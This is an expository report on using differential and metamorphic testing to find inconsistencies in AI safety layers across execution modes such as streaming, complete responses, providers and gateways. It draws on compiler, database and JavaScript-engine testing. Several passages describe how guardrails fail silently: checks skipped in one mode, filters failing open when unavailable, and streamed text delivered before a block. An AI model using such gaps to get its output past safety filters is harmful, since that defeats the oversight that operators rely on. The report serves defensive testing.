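# Differential testing across execution modes to find inconsistencies in AI safety layers

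## What a safety layer is and how its execution modes differ

Differential testing is a way to find software faults by giving the same input to two or more comparable systems and examining where their outputs differ. It could be applied to the safety layer of an AI system, the software that screens what users send to a model and what the model sends back. A safety layer usually runs in more than one way. The same checks may apply to a reply that appears on the screen word by word and to one that arrives whole, or to the same model rented from different cloud companies. The checks should reach the same conclusion about the same text each time, so a difference may indicate a fault.

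*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, notes that most closed models served through an API include some built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters. It also reports a growing recognition that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. A tester may therefore find a well-behaved model inside a faulty layer, and the faults may be ordinary software faults, such as a check that never ran.

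A safety layer consists of guardrails and a safety wrapper. A guardrail is a single check on a model's input or output, such as a classifier trained to recognise threats, a pattern match for card numbers, or a rule. The safety wrapper is the software around the model that passes text to the guardrails and acts on their results. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a code library for developers, is one such wrapper. The developer replaces the standard code that sends requests to the model with the library's version, which makes the same calls and runs the configured checks each time.

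### One request, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant why a payment failed. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical order of events in Bedrock, the service for renting models from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The wrapper first passes the question to the input guardrails, which check it against every configured policy in parallel to save time. If they find a violation, the wrapper discards the model's work and the customer gets a message that the bank wrote in advance. Otherwise the model's answer goes to the output guardrails. If these find a violation, the customer gets the prewritten message or, for personal details, an answer with those details masked. An answer that passes every check goes unaltered to the bank's application, which shows it to the customer.

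OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends using input guardrails to block disallowed requests before the main model runs, and output guardrails to validate or redact the final text before it leaves the system.

A verdict is what a guardrail concludes about a piece of text, for example safe or unsafe. Enforcement is what the wrapper does with the verdict: block, redact, stop the stream, log, or nothing. An operator can deliberately let text through despite an unsafe verdict. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a choice between blocking, masking and only detecting, and gives an example record from a violence filter in detect mode. The record contains "detected: true" and "action: NONE". The filter had found violence with low confidence, and its strength setting was high, so even a low-confidence finding would normally lead to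 a block. The text went through because the operator had switched enforcement off to observe the filter. Microsoft offers a similar choice for some of its filters, between an "annotate" mode that only reports flagged content and a "filter" mode that also removes it.

Two runs of a system can produce the same verdict and still treat the user differently. A tester who looks only at the output cannot tell whether a guardrail missed a text or flagged it with no effect on the output, and these two faults need fixes in different parts of the system.

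A second confusion lies between a refusal and a block. A refusal comes from the model: it writes, in ordinary prose, that it won't help. A block comes from the wrapper. To the customer they may look alike, but the program that receives them sees different things. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases, and calls all of them refusals:

- When a classifier intervenes during a streamed response, the response ends with a machine-readable stop reason, "refusal".
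- When the input fails a validation or copyright check, the caller gets an error with the code 400.
- When the model itself declines, the caller gets a normal text response with no special mark.

In this report, only the last of these is a refusal, and the other two are blocks. The distinction matters when comparing results because a model's wording, and sometimes its decision, varies from run to run. If the model refuses in one run and complies in another, the output guardrails received two different texts, so different outcomes are not evidence of a fault in the wrapper.

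Monitoring error rates will also miss some blocks. Anthropic warns that a classifier's intervention arrives as a successful response, with HTTP status code 200, so it isn't counted as an error.

### What makes one mode different from another

An execution mode is one way of running the same system. Four things define it: how the response reaches the user, which provider runs the model, which product or programming interface carries the request, and which settings apply.

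Delivery is the most visible of these. In streaming mode the user receives the response piece by piece while the model is still generating it. In complete-response mode the model finishes before anything goes out. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* shows what this does to enforcement. If the filter finds harmful content in a complete response, the caller normally gets no text at all, though in rare cases a long response comes back in part. If it finds the same content in a stream, the stream ends there, and the user keeps whatever arrived earlier. One verdict can thus leave one user with an empty screen and another with half an answer. (A guardrail on a stream may also have to judge the beginning of a text before the end exists.)

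Developers often call complete-response mode "batch mode", but "batch" has two other meanings in this field. A batch job is a set of requests submitted together for offline processing. OpenAI's *Batch API*, for instance, accepts a file of up to 50,000 requests and returns the results within 24 hours at half the usual price. The results may come back in a different order, so a tester comparing them with live results has to match them by the identifier that each request carries. Batch size is the number of requests that the hardware computes at once, which a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't choose or see. To avoid confusion, the rest of this report never uses "batch" on its own.

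Batch jobs are a third form of delivery and report blocks in their own way. Anthropic labels a blocked request in a batch job "succeeded" and notes the refusal inside the result, so a script that only counts failed items would miss the refusal.

The provider can also vary. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same model can run behind different surrounding software. Many companies add a gateway, a server that forwards requests to several providers and may run guardrails on the way. A gateway lets one policy cover every provider, but the way it applies that policy can still differ between them. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a product for connecting AI agents to company data, the administrator sees one guardrail, but it works in two ways. For most providers, the gateway holds back each piece of a streamed response until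 the guardrail has allowed it. For Amazon's Bedrock, the gateway leaves the evaluation to Bedrock, which does it as part of the model call.

Providers also signal the same event in different ways. Microsoft returns a 400 error when its filter blocks a prompt, and a success code with the finish reason "content_filter" when it blocks a response. Anthropic uses a 400 error for failed validation and reports a classifier's block as a stop reason. A naive comparison of the two companies' status codes would find many differences, nearly all of them only in how the companies report events.

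A single provider can accept requests through different products and interfaces. AWS lists four operations that can carry a guardrail: the streaming and complete-response versions of its InvokeModel and Converse interfaces. The same guardrails also work with its products for building agents and searching documents. Somebody had to connect the code for each of these paths to the guardrails.

Configuration settings multiply the number of execution modes. The gateway software LiteLLM can apply Amazon's filters to responses. In the setup that LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes, the default is to withhold a streamed response until the whole text has passed the check, then deliver it all at once. An operator can change the configuration to let the text stream and run the check as an audit. Even a single Bedrock content filter applied to responses has three strengths (low, medium, high) and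 two possible actions (block or detect), and it can run under four operations. That makes 24 modes for one filter at one provider, without counting gateways, and few teams are likely to have tried them all by hand.

### The oracle problem

Testing any of these modes the ordinary way requires knowing the right answer, and software engineers call whatever supplies it a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of 694 publications, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden and defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem, which hardly arises for a program that squares numbers but is severe for a guardrail. Microsoft's main filter sorts text into four categories of harm at four levels of severity. Such a filter handles a great deal of text,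 and for nearly all of it nobody has written down the correct category and level. Even two careful people may disagree about whether a paragraph from a war novel is violent to a low or a medium degree.

One way to get expected answers for tests is to take them from what the developer has promised. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models. Its method uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to determine which prompts count as tests and whether a refusal is the right result. This gives expected answers only where the documentation makes a claim.

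The other response is differential testing, which compares verdicts without deciding which is right. For example, a tester can take a recorded reply containing the paragraph from the war novel and pass it through the wrapper twice under the same policy, once as a stream and once as a complete response. If one run blocks the paragraph as violent and the other delivers it in full, the tester has found a disagreement and can look for its cause without settling how violent the paragraph is.

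Metamorphic testing, a close relative of differential testing, needs only one execution mode. It checks a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how outputs should relate when the tester changes an input in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives a simple example for language models, in which paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. Similarly, if a guardrail correctly masks an e-mail address in a message, the tester might add a sentence about the weather to the start and run the message again. If the address is no longer masked, something is wrong, and the tester can see this without anyone having labeled the new message.

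The two methods are less distinct than they look. Barr and colleagues count everything that can affect a system's behaviour as part of the stimulus, including configuration and platform settings, so switching the mode is a known change to the input. Two modes can therefore be worth comparing even when they should not give the same result. For example, on Amazon's scale, a filter set to high strength blocks on weaker evidence than one set to low, so the high setting should block every text that the low setting blocks. A text that only the low setting blocks is worth investigating.

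The survey has exact terms for the limits of what agreement between modes can prove. Suppose G is a hypothetical oracle that is always right, and D is the oracle the tester actually has. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a), where a is a test together with its observed result), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). If D accepts whenever the two modes agree, it is not sound, because both modes can miss the same threat. Comparison alone cannot fix this, and a guardrail that misses the same threats in every mode will pass every such test. D is not complete either, because two modes can differ for a legitimate reason, which gives the tester a false alarm. False alarms are more tractable if the tester knows which differences to expect.

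### Intended, accidental and random differences

Vendors create some differences deliberately and document them. Portkey, a gateway company, checks a streamed response only after the stream has ended, then sends the findings as an extra message. For streamed responses, it does not block, retry or switch to another model, as it can with complete ones. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its Guardrails library, labeled complete responses "safe, default" and streaming "fast but less safe". Microsoft, by contrast, offers its check on whether an answer is grounded in the user's source documents only for streaming. These differences are not bugs, but they may still leave the user less protected in one mode than in the other, and fixing that requires a different design choice.

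Other differences are random. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test of the open model Qwen3-8B, set always to pick the highest-scoring next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The same prompt was run alone and then in batches of 8, 32 and 128. The output from the batch of 8 diverged from the original at token 58, while the outputs from the two larger batches matched it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes such differences to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which depends on which requests share the hardware. A difference in the last digit can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is picked. The text then differs from that point on, and a guardrail may correctly give it a different verdict.

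Accidental differences are undocumented bugs. For example, LiteLLM (2026) fixed a bug in which guardrails attached to a particular model ran on streamed responses but silently failed to run on complete ones.

Intended behaviour, randomness and bugs can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Microsoft states that if its filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still carries the normal success code and finish reason, and only an error message in a separate field shows that filtering failed. This behaviour is intended and documented, but it will look random, or like a bug, to a tester who sends the same text twice and sees it blocked only once. Filter updates can also mislead testers. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so a streaming test from last week and a complete-response test from today may have run against different filters.

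Any large comparison of modes will therefore reveal both deliberate and accidental differences. It is an open question whether testers can systematically identify the accidental ones, including those nobody thought to look for, without getting more false alarms than they can handle.

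## How differential testing works and what it has found

Compiler developers had to separate bugs from legitimate differences long before safety layers existed. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a computer can run, and one wrong translation can make a correct program give wrong answers. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL looked for such errors. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and examined the cases where the results differed.

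### McKeeman's procedure

The work starts with generating tests. A compiler rejects nearly all random text as soon as it starts reading, which leaves most of its code untested. McKeeman's team therefore generated tests at seven levels of quality:

1. random characters
2. random sequences of valid words, separators and spaces
3. programs with correct syntax
4. programs that also combine types of data correctly
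5. programs that obey every rule a compiler can check before running them
6. programs that also break no rules while they run
7. programs built around a realistic template

Even tests at the low levels found bugs. At level 1, a line too long for its buffer crashed one compiler. At level 2, the number 1E1000 crashed another, and at level 3 a compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. The first interesting comparisons came at level 4, where some programs ran and produced output. Someone testing guardrails could use similar levels, from random characters up to realistic conversations that contain something the guardrail should catch.

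McKeeman also counted command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables as inputs, and called them "forgotten inputs". The first test with randomly generated flags showed that the compiler could not compile its own header files. A safety wrapper's execution mode is an input of this kind, so varying only the prompts will leave most modes untested.

Next, a master program sends each test to all the compilers, waits for them to finish and files the result. If the compiler under test crashes or runs forever, the test goes into a folder for that kind of failure. If every compiled program runs to the end but the outputs differ, it goes into a folder for differences. Tests on which all the compilers agree go in the bin, and so do tests that crash one of the comparison compilers, because DIGITAL was not trying to debug its competitors' products. (It did so anyway: most of the bugs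 that turned up were in the comparison compilers.)

Some differences are not bugs. The C standard leaves certain operations undefined, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, and two compilers may handle them differently without either being wrong. Whenever a test produced a difference, the tool generated the same program again with a check around every arithmetic operation. If a check failed on the second run, the tool discarded the test. The team also printed only a few digits of each decimal number because they were not interested in rounding differences.

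The last step is reduction. A generated program had 500 to 600 lines, too long for a bug report. The tool tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change only if the failure persisted. It repeated this until no simplification worked, which often took 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a few lines. If a guardrail blocks a long chatbot response in only one mode, the same technique could shrink the response to the sentence responsible.

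Developers did not welcome the results. McKeeman reports retorts such as "Nobody would do that" and "That error is not important", and he thought these objections had a substantial basis. A team with a backlog of customer complaints gains little from a machine that adds to it, and a random tester keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. One test, with 10,000 nested parentheses, brought down a shared server. McKeeman advised using the method on software that has few known errors, and only if its developers see a need for better testing.

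### Bugs in compilers and certificate checks

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) took the procedure much further with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. A test harness compiles the program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, a majority vote identifies which one is probably wrong.

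Csmith's main advance was to avoid generating most of the test programs that would otherwise have to be discarded. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, plus 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between alternatives. Csmith writes programs whose results depend on none of them, so each program has a single correct result on a given type of machine. If two compilers produce different results, at least one is wrong.

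In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Csmith found the most crash bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, so shrinking the failing programs mattered here as well.

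Csmith eventually found few new bugs in GCC and LLVM, though other tools still found many. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, call this saturation and attribute it to biases in a generator that keep it from reaching some parts of the compiler. Their own generator, YARPGen, found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler over two years. A test that finds no inconsistencies therefore applies only to the kinds of input its generator can produce. If a tester gives a wrapper only English prose, agreement between its modes is weak evidence about how they treat tables or code.

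YARPGen's results also answer part of the objection McKeeman heard. Developers had fixed 194 of the 221 bugs by the time of publication. About 10% of the LLVM bugs also turned up independently in real projects, such as the SQLite database and the Chromium browser, but only one of the GCC bugs did.

Of the 221 bugs, 115 were crashes, which a tester can notice without comparing anything. In the other 106, the compiler finished normally but produced a faulty program. Comparison is most useful for faults that don't cause a crash, such as a guardrail silently failing to run.

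Certificate checking is closer to a guardrail's work, because its output is a decision to accept or reject. When a browser connects to a secure website, a software library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, decides whether to accept the site's certificate. Researchers have compared these libraries using "frankencerts", which they made by randomly combining parts of real certificates. If one library accepts a frankencert and another rejects it, one of them may have a security hole. With random combination, a tester may need a great many certificates to find one bug, so later tools use the results from earlier certificates to choose new ones, for example by tracking which parts of the library's code each certificate reached.

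### Comparing modes of a single program

DIGITAL could use other companies' compilers for comparison, but an operator usually has only one safety wrapper. The closer precedent is therefore testing that compares a program with itself running in a different mode.

Compiler testers do this too, by comparing optimisation levels. These settings control how much the compiler tries to speed up the translated program, from no optimisation (-O0) to a great deal (-O3), and they must not change the program's results. According to Livinskii and colleagues, all correct compilers at all optimisation levels must produce programs that print the same checksum, at least on the same platform. If changing the options changes the checksum, the compiler has a bug. Yang and colleagues ran one million random programs through many versions of GCC and LLVM at five optimisation levels each, which took 20 machines about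 a week and a half.

When two modes disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is at fault, because the simpler mode can be wrong. Programmers who suspect a compiler bug often turn the optimiser off, but Yang and colleagues found 23 bugs that appear with optimisation off, 4 in GCC and 19 in LLVM. The LiteLLM bug described earlier is a similar case in a safety wrapper, since the guardrails skipped the complete responses, which should be the easier ones to check.

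JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages, are a closer parallel. An engine starts by interpreting the code step by step. If a piece of code runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into faster machine code while the page is in use. To gain speed, the JIT compiler makes assumptions, such as that a variable will always hold a whole number, and the engine falls back to slower code when an assumption fails. The results should be the same in either mode.

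*Dumpling*, a 2025 paper, presents a tool that compares the full internal state of optimised and unoptimised execution. Earlier tools inserted functions into the JavaScript code to read variables. They could detect only some differences, and the inserted functions inhibited the optimisations under test. Dumpling instead modifies the engine to record its own state at frequent intervals, even in the middle of an optimised function. It found eight new bugs in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, which other testers had already searched thoroughly. Google paid the researchers $11,000 in rewards.

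Testers of safety wrappers face the same choice of what to compare. With enforcement off, two modes can deliver the same sentence even though the guardrail flagged it in one and never received it in the other. Testers can detect the missed check only by comparing the recorded verdicts, and it will matter once the operator turns enforcement on.

Some modes rarely occur in normal use, so testers have to force them. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine with a formal proof of safety. The proof does not cover whether programs give the right results, so the developers test for that by running eleven programs in four modes:

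- with the interpreter only
- with the JIT compiler starting at its default threshold of 200
- with compilation on the first call
- with compilation on the second call and up to 1,000 fallbacks allowed

In the last of these modes, the compiler makes its assumptions after seeing only one call, so they often fail and the fallback code runs far more often than usual. The developers compare every output with that of Node.js, an established program for running JavaScript, which lets them catch errors that all four modes share. They also run 204 hostile inputs in every mode, including code nested 200,000 levels deep, to look for crashes and time-outs. They do not say how many bugs they found, but they report that a failing comparison could locate in minutes a bug that would have taken hours to find from a stuck proof. A safety wrapper's settings allow similar stress tests, such as delivering a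 response in unusually small pieces.

### Noise, flakiness and running time

The best evidence on how differential testing fares in everyday use comes from Google. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) draws on a survey of 117 engineers, interviews with five users, and the logs of 2,104 differential tests that had run 282,423 times in all. These tests mostly compare a trusted version of a program with one that has new changes. Both versions process the same data, often a large sample from real use.

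Of the engineers who replied, about 58% rated the method's usefulness at 8 or more out of 10. About 60% valued how much code such large samples exercise, and 53% valued testing the real production system instead of a simplified copy. One wrote that the tests capture "completely unexpected things that you cannot think of", so the method may also help find wrapper bugs that nobody has thought to look for. Only about 19% of the engineers approached had replied, however, and they may be keener on the method than their colleagues. Gulzar and colleagues found no team that had replaced its ordinary tests with differential ones.

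The most common complaint, from 66 engineers, was slowness. A typical test took between 30 minutes and an hour, and 24 engineers reported more than two hours. In tests that finished within half an hour, comparing the outputs took 63% of the time. Around 50 engineers complained of flakiness, meaning that a test gives different results on different runs of the same program. Nearly as many found the output hard to understand.

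Either 93,921 or 168,901 of the logged runs ended with a difference; the paper's text and table swap two of the counts. Even the lower number is a third of all runs. Many of these differences were presumably the intended effect of a change, but somebody had to check them. One engineer's team ran the same program on both sides, and the test still reported a significant regression. For a safety wrapper, comparing a mode with itself in this way is an easy first measure of how much disagreement is only noise.

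The noise also grows with the scale of testing. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) reports more than 10,000 distinct differences between JavaScript engines from two days of testing on 50 processor cores. Most such differences are legitimate. For example, when a program retrieves the source text of certain functions, one engine includes the function's name and two others omit it, and the language standard permits both. Grouping similar differences reduces the work, but a novice may still need over half an hour per group.

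Srinivasan and colleagues used a team of AI agents to do the sorting. One isolates the code that causes the difference, another looks up what the standard requires, and a third checks the finding by running code. On past cases, the system recognised 84% of the real bugs, with a false positive rate of 18%. It also found eight previously unreported bugs in current engines. This makes large campaigns more practical if testers can accept missing about one real bug in six. The system relies on JavaScript's long and precise public standard. A similar system for safety wrappers would have to consult vendors' documentation, which is much less complete.

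### When both systems are wrong in the same way

Two systems can agree and both be wrong. The best-known evidence on how often this happens comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

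Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

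Some joint failures would occur by chance alone. Let pᵢ be the share of cases on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = p₁P₀/(1 − p₁) + p₂P₀/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇P₀/(1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more fail together is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this gives 127 joint failures in a million cases. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

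Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact mathematics but does at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so they cannot have come from having the same teacher.

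Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the agents the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. On a million cases, they counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main cause was again a geometry error: many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages. Diversity still helped, since a majority vote among three programs cut the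 average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Joint failures are an even greater problem when comparing guardrails. Each of the students' programs produced 241 values per case, so two programs could both fail and still give different outputs. A guardrail that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong about a text in only one way, so two that are both wrong about it will always agree.

Experience with compilers has been much better. Yang and colleagues knew of Knight and Leveson's result, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program, or a vote without a clear winner. They hypothesize that most bugs arise while a compiler is working on its own internal version of the program, and that these versions differ greatly between compilers. Livinskii and colleagues also report that shared wrong answers are very rare. However, Knight and Leveson had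 a reference program that exposed joint failures, and Csmith has none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would not detect an error if every compiler gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement can still count as evidence when a test has a record of finding faults. Csmith found wrong translations in every compiler the team tested except the development version of CompCert, most of whose code has been mathematically proved correct. About six years of processor time turned up none there. That result is informative because Csmith had found faults in the other compilers. Agreement in a cross-mode test that has never caught a wrapper bug cannot offer the same assurance.

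The compilers in those votes were separate products, though. Regehr, who worked on both Csmith and YARPGen, notes that dozens of independent C compilers exist. Comparing several modes of one compiler gives much less protection, as a bug found by Csmith illustrates. A version of GCC that shipped with the Ubuntu operating system miscompiled a short function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255. The compiled program evaluated this as true at every optimisation level, so comparing only those levels would have missed the error. It would have shown up in a comparison with another compiler or with the standard version of GCC, which did not have the bug.

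Two modes of one safety wrapper share a classifier, and usually a policy and much of the code, so they are more like this copy of GCC than like independent compilers. When both modes pass the classifier the same text, they get all the same classifier mistakes, whereas the students' mistakes overlapped only in part. Comparing the modes can therefore find faults only in what they do differently, such as how each one connects to the guardrails, divides up the text and acts on the verdicts.

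Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous texts, and a bug in the streaming code skips the check on another 30. Complete-response mode then lets 50 through, and streaming mode lets 80 through. Comparing the two modes reveals the 30 but none of the 50, because both modes miss them. The modes agree on 97% of the texts, but that figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. Adding more modes would not reveal the 50 either, and it could mislead a tester who relies on voting. If four out of five modes run the same faulty code, the one that works will look faulty.

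Classifiers built separately by two providers are closer to independent compilers, and comparing them could reveal some of the texts that only one of them misses. It would also produce more false alarms, since two classifiers can reasonably disagree about which texts to flag. The comparison could still miss shared errors, as Knight and Leveson's result suggests, because separate teams may find the same texts hard to judge. To test a shared classifier, a tester needs a reference from outside the shared code, as SafeJIT's developers have in Node.js. This could be a collection of texts with known correct verdicts, or a canary, a harmless marker that the guardrail must catch in every mode.

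## How metamorphic testing works and what it has found

If every mode uses the same classifier, comparing the modes cannot reveal that classifier's mistakes. Metamorphic testing can reveal some of them, because it compares a system's answers to related inputs. The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. They noted that software testers investigate the tests that fail and usually ignore the ones that pass, and argued that a passing test is still useful because a tester can build the next test from its result.

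### Building a new test from a correct answer

One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It uses binary search, which compares the number with the middle element and then continues in the half that must contain it. They planted a bug that makes the program skip the element just after the middle when it searches the upper half.

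A search for 25 still gives the right answer. The program compares 25 with 15, which is in position 4, skips 18 and finds 25 in position 6. Most testers would move on, but the result gives two more tests: a search for the number before 25 should return position 5, and a search for the number after it should return position 7. The program fails both. When it searches for 18, it skips that element and reports that 18 isn't in the list. When it searches for 40, it gets as far as 25, skips an element again and goes past the end of the list.

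The rule that connects these tests is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. If f is the system under test and x₁, …, xₙ are two or more inputs, then

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. Here the source input is x₁ = 25. The transformation takes the number just before it in the list, so the follow-up input is x₂ = 18. Rₒ requires that f(x₂) = f(x₁) − 1. Since f(25) = 6, f(18) should be 5, but the program returns −1, its code for "not found". This violates Rₒ, so at least one of the two outputs must be wrong.

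The position of 25 in a list of seven numbers is easy to check by eye. Chen and colleagues also give a harder example, a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter route exists takes about as much work as finding the shortest one. The tester can instead swap the start and destination and check that the distance stays the same. In their example, a planted bug makes the program report a distance of 34 from c to a, and the swap exposes the error because the program reports a different distance from a to c.

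This relation holds only if every connection can be used in both directions. In a city with one-way streets, the way back may be longer, and a tester who forgot this would report a bug in a correct program. Every metamorphic test depends on an assumption like this about its subject.

### Results in compilers and databases

In some software the claim is easy to guarantee. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes Orion, a tool that runs a program on a given input, records which statements never execute, and randomly deletes some of them. On the same input, the shortened program must produce the same output as the original. If it doesn't, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of them.

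Orion found one such bug with a small program from GCC's own test suite. The program contains ten checks, each of which aborts the run if a value is wrong. No check ever fails, and every compiler the team tried handled the program correctly. Orion removed the abort command from five of the checks, which should have made no difference. But the function containing the checks was now short enough for Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, to copy it into the place where the program calls it. Two of Clang's optimisations then interfered with each other, and the compiler left out instructions that set the initial values.

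In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers had fixed more than 100 of them by publication. Most were mistranslations, whereas Csmith, the random program generator, had mostly found crashes. The two tools also worked well together, since many of the programs Orion altered came from Csmith. Later tools insert code as well as deleting it, and one of them, Hermes, can also change code that does run, according to *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025). The web page of UC Davis' *EMI Project*, which continues this work, lists 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, 1,007 of them fixed.

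Orion needs only one compiler. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) names two drawbacks of comparing several compilers: they must all implement the feature under test in the same way, and a bug they share stays hidden. A metamorphic test can expose a shared bug if it affects either the original program or the altered one, but not both.

Database developers have run into the first of these drawbacks. Cockroach Labs, which makes CockroachDB, considered checking its database's results against those of another database, PostgreSQL. According to the slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020), the company said it could not, because the two systems interpret some queries differently. Anyone comparing two providers' guardrails will have a similar problem if the providers define their categories of harm differently.

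Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, solved this problem with a metamorphic relation. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a condition can be true, false or, when data are missing, unknown. A tester can therefore ask for all the rows, then run separate queries for the rows where the condition is true, false and unknown. Together, the three partial results must contain the same rows as the full result. Rigger (2022) gives an example from MySQL in which two tables hold the values 0.0 and −0.0. A query for all combinations returns one pair, but the three partial queries return nothing because MySQL fails to find the pair when asked for equal values.

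Rigger and Su used this relation to find 175 bugs in MySQL, SQLite, CockroachDB and other widely used systems, and developers fixed 125 of them. In 77 cases the database silently returned a wrong result, which users are less likely to notice than the crashes and error messages in the remaining cases.

### Half a million tests of language models

Reliable relations are harder to find for systems that process language. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated such relations explicitly, and collected 191 relations for 24 kinds of task. They implemented 36 of these and tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

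A typical relation is that extra spaces should not change an answer. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o was given a text stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. The text doesn't contain the answer, and the model correctly answered "unknown". After the tool added spaces at random, the model answered "cirque". The test caught this error by comparing the two answers, so nobody had to supply the right one.

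Across 561,267 tests, the models violated the metamorphic relations 18% of the time on average. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The average rate varied more by task, from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction, than by model, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

The test inputs came from collections with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check how often the method missed an error. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. In about 11%, the relation did not hold although the original answer was right, as with the cirque, so checking only that answer would have missed the problem. Labelled answers caught more errors overall, but metamorphic tests caught different ones and also work on the many texts without labelled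 answers.

Many of the broken relations were false alarms. The team checked a sample of more than 900 by hand and judged about 62% to be real errors. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper about the tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

The false alarms had two main sources. Sometimes the transformation changed the meaning. Replacing "great" with "superb" leaves the answers to most questions about a film unchanged, but it may rightly raise a sentiment score. In other cases, the comparison software treated two acceptable answers as different. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that answers "son" once and "successor" another time has made no mistake. This second problem did not arise when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because only three answers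 are possible. A guardrail's verdict is also one of a few fixed values, so testers of guardrails can mostly avoid this problem, but they still have to watch for changes in meaning.

Repeating failed tests did not help Cho and colleagues filter out false alarms, because real errors were no more likely to persist. They ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had examined by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs.

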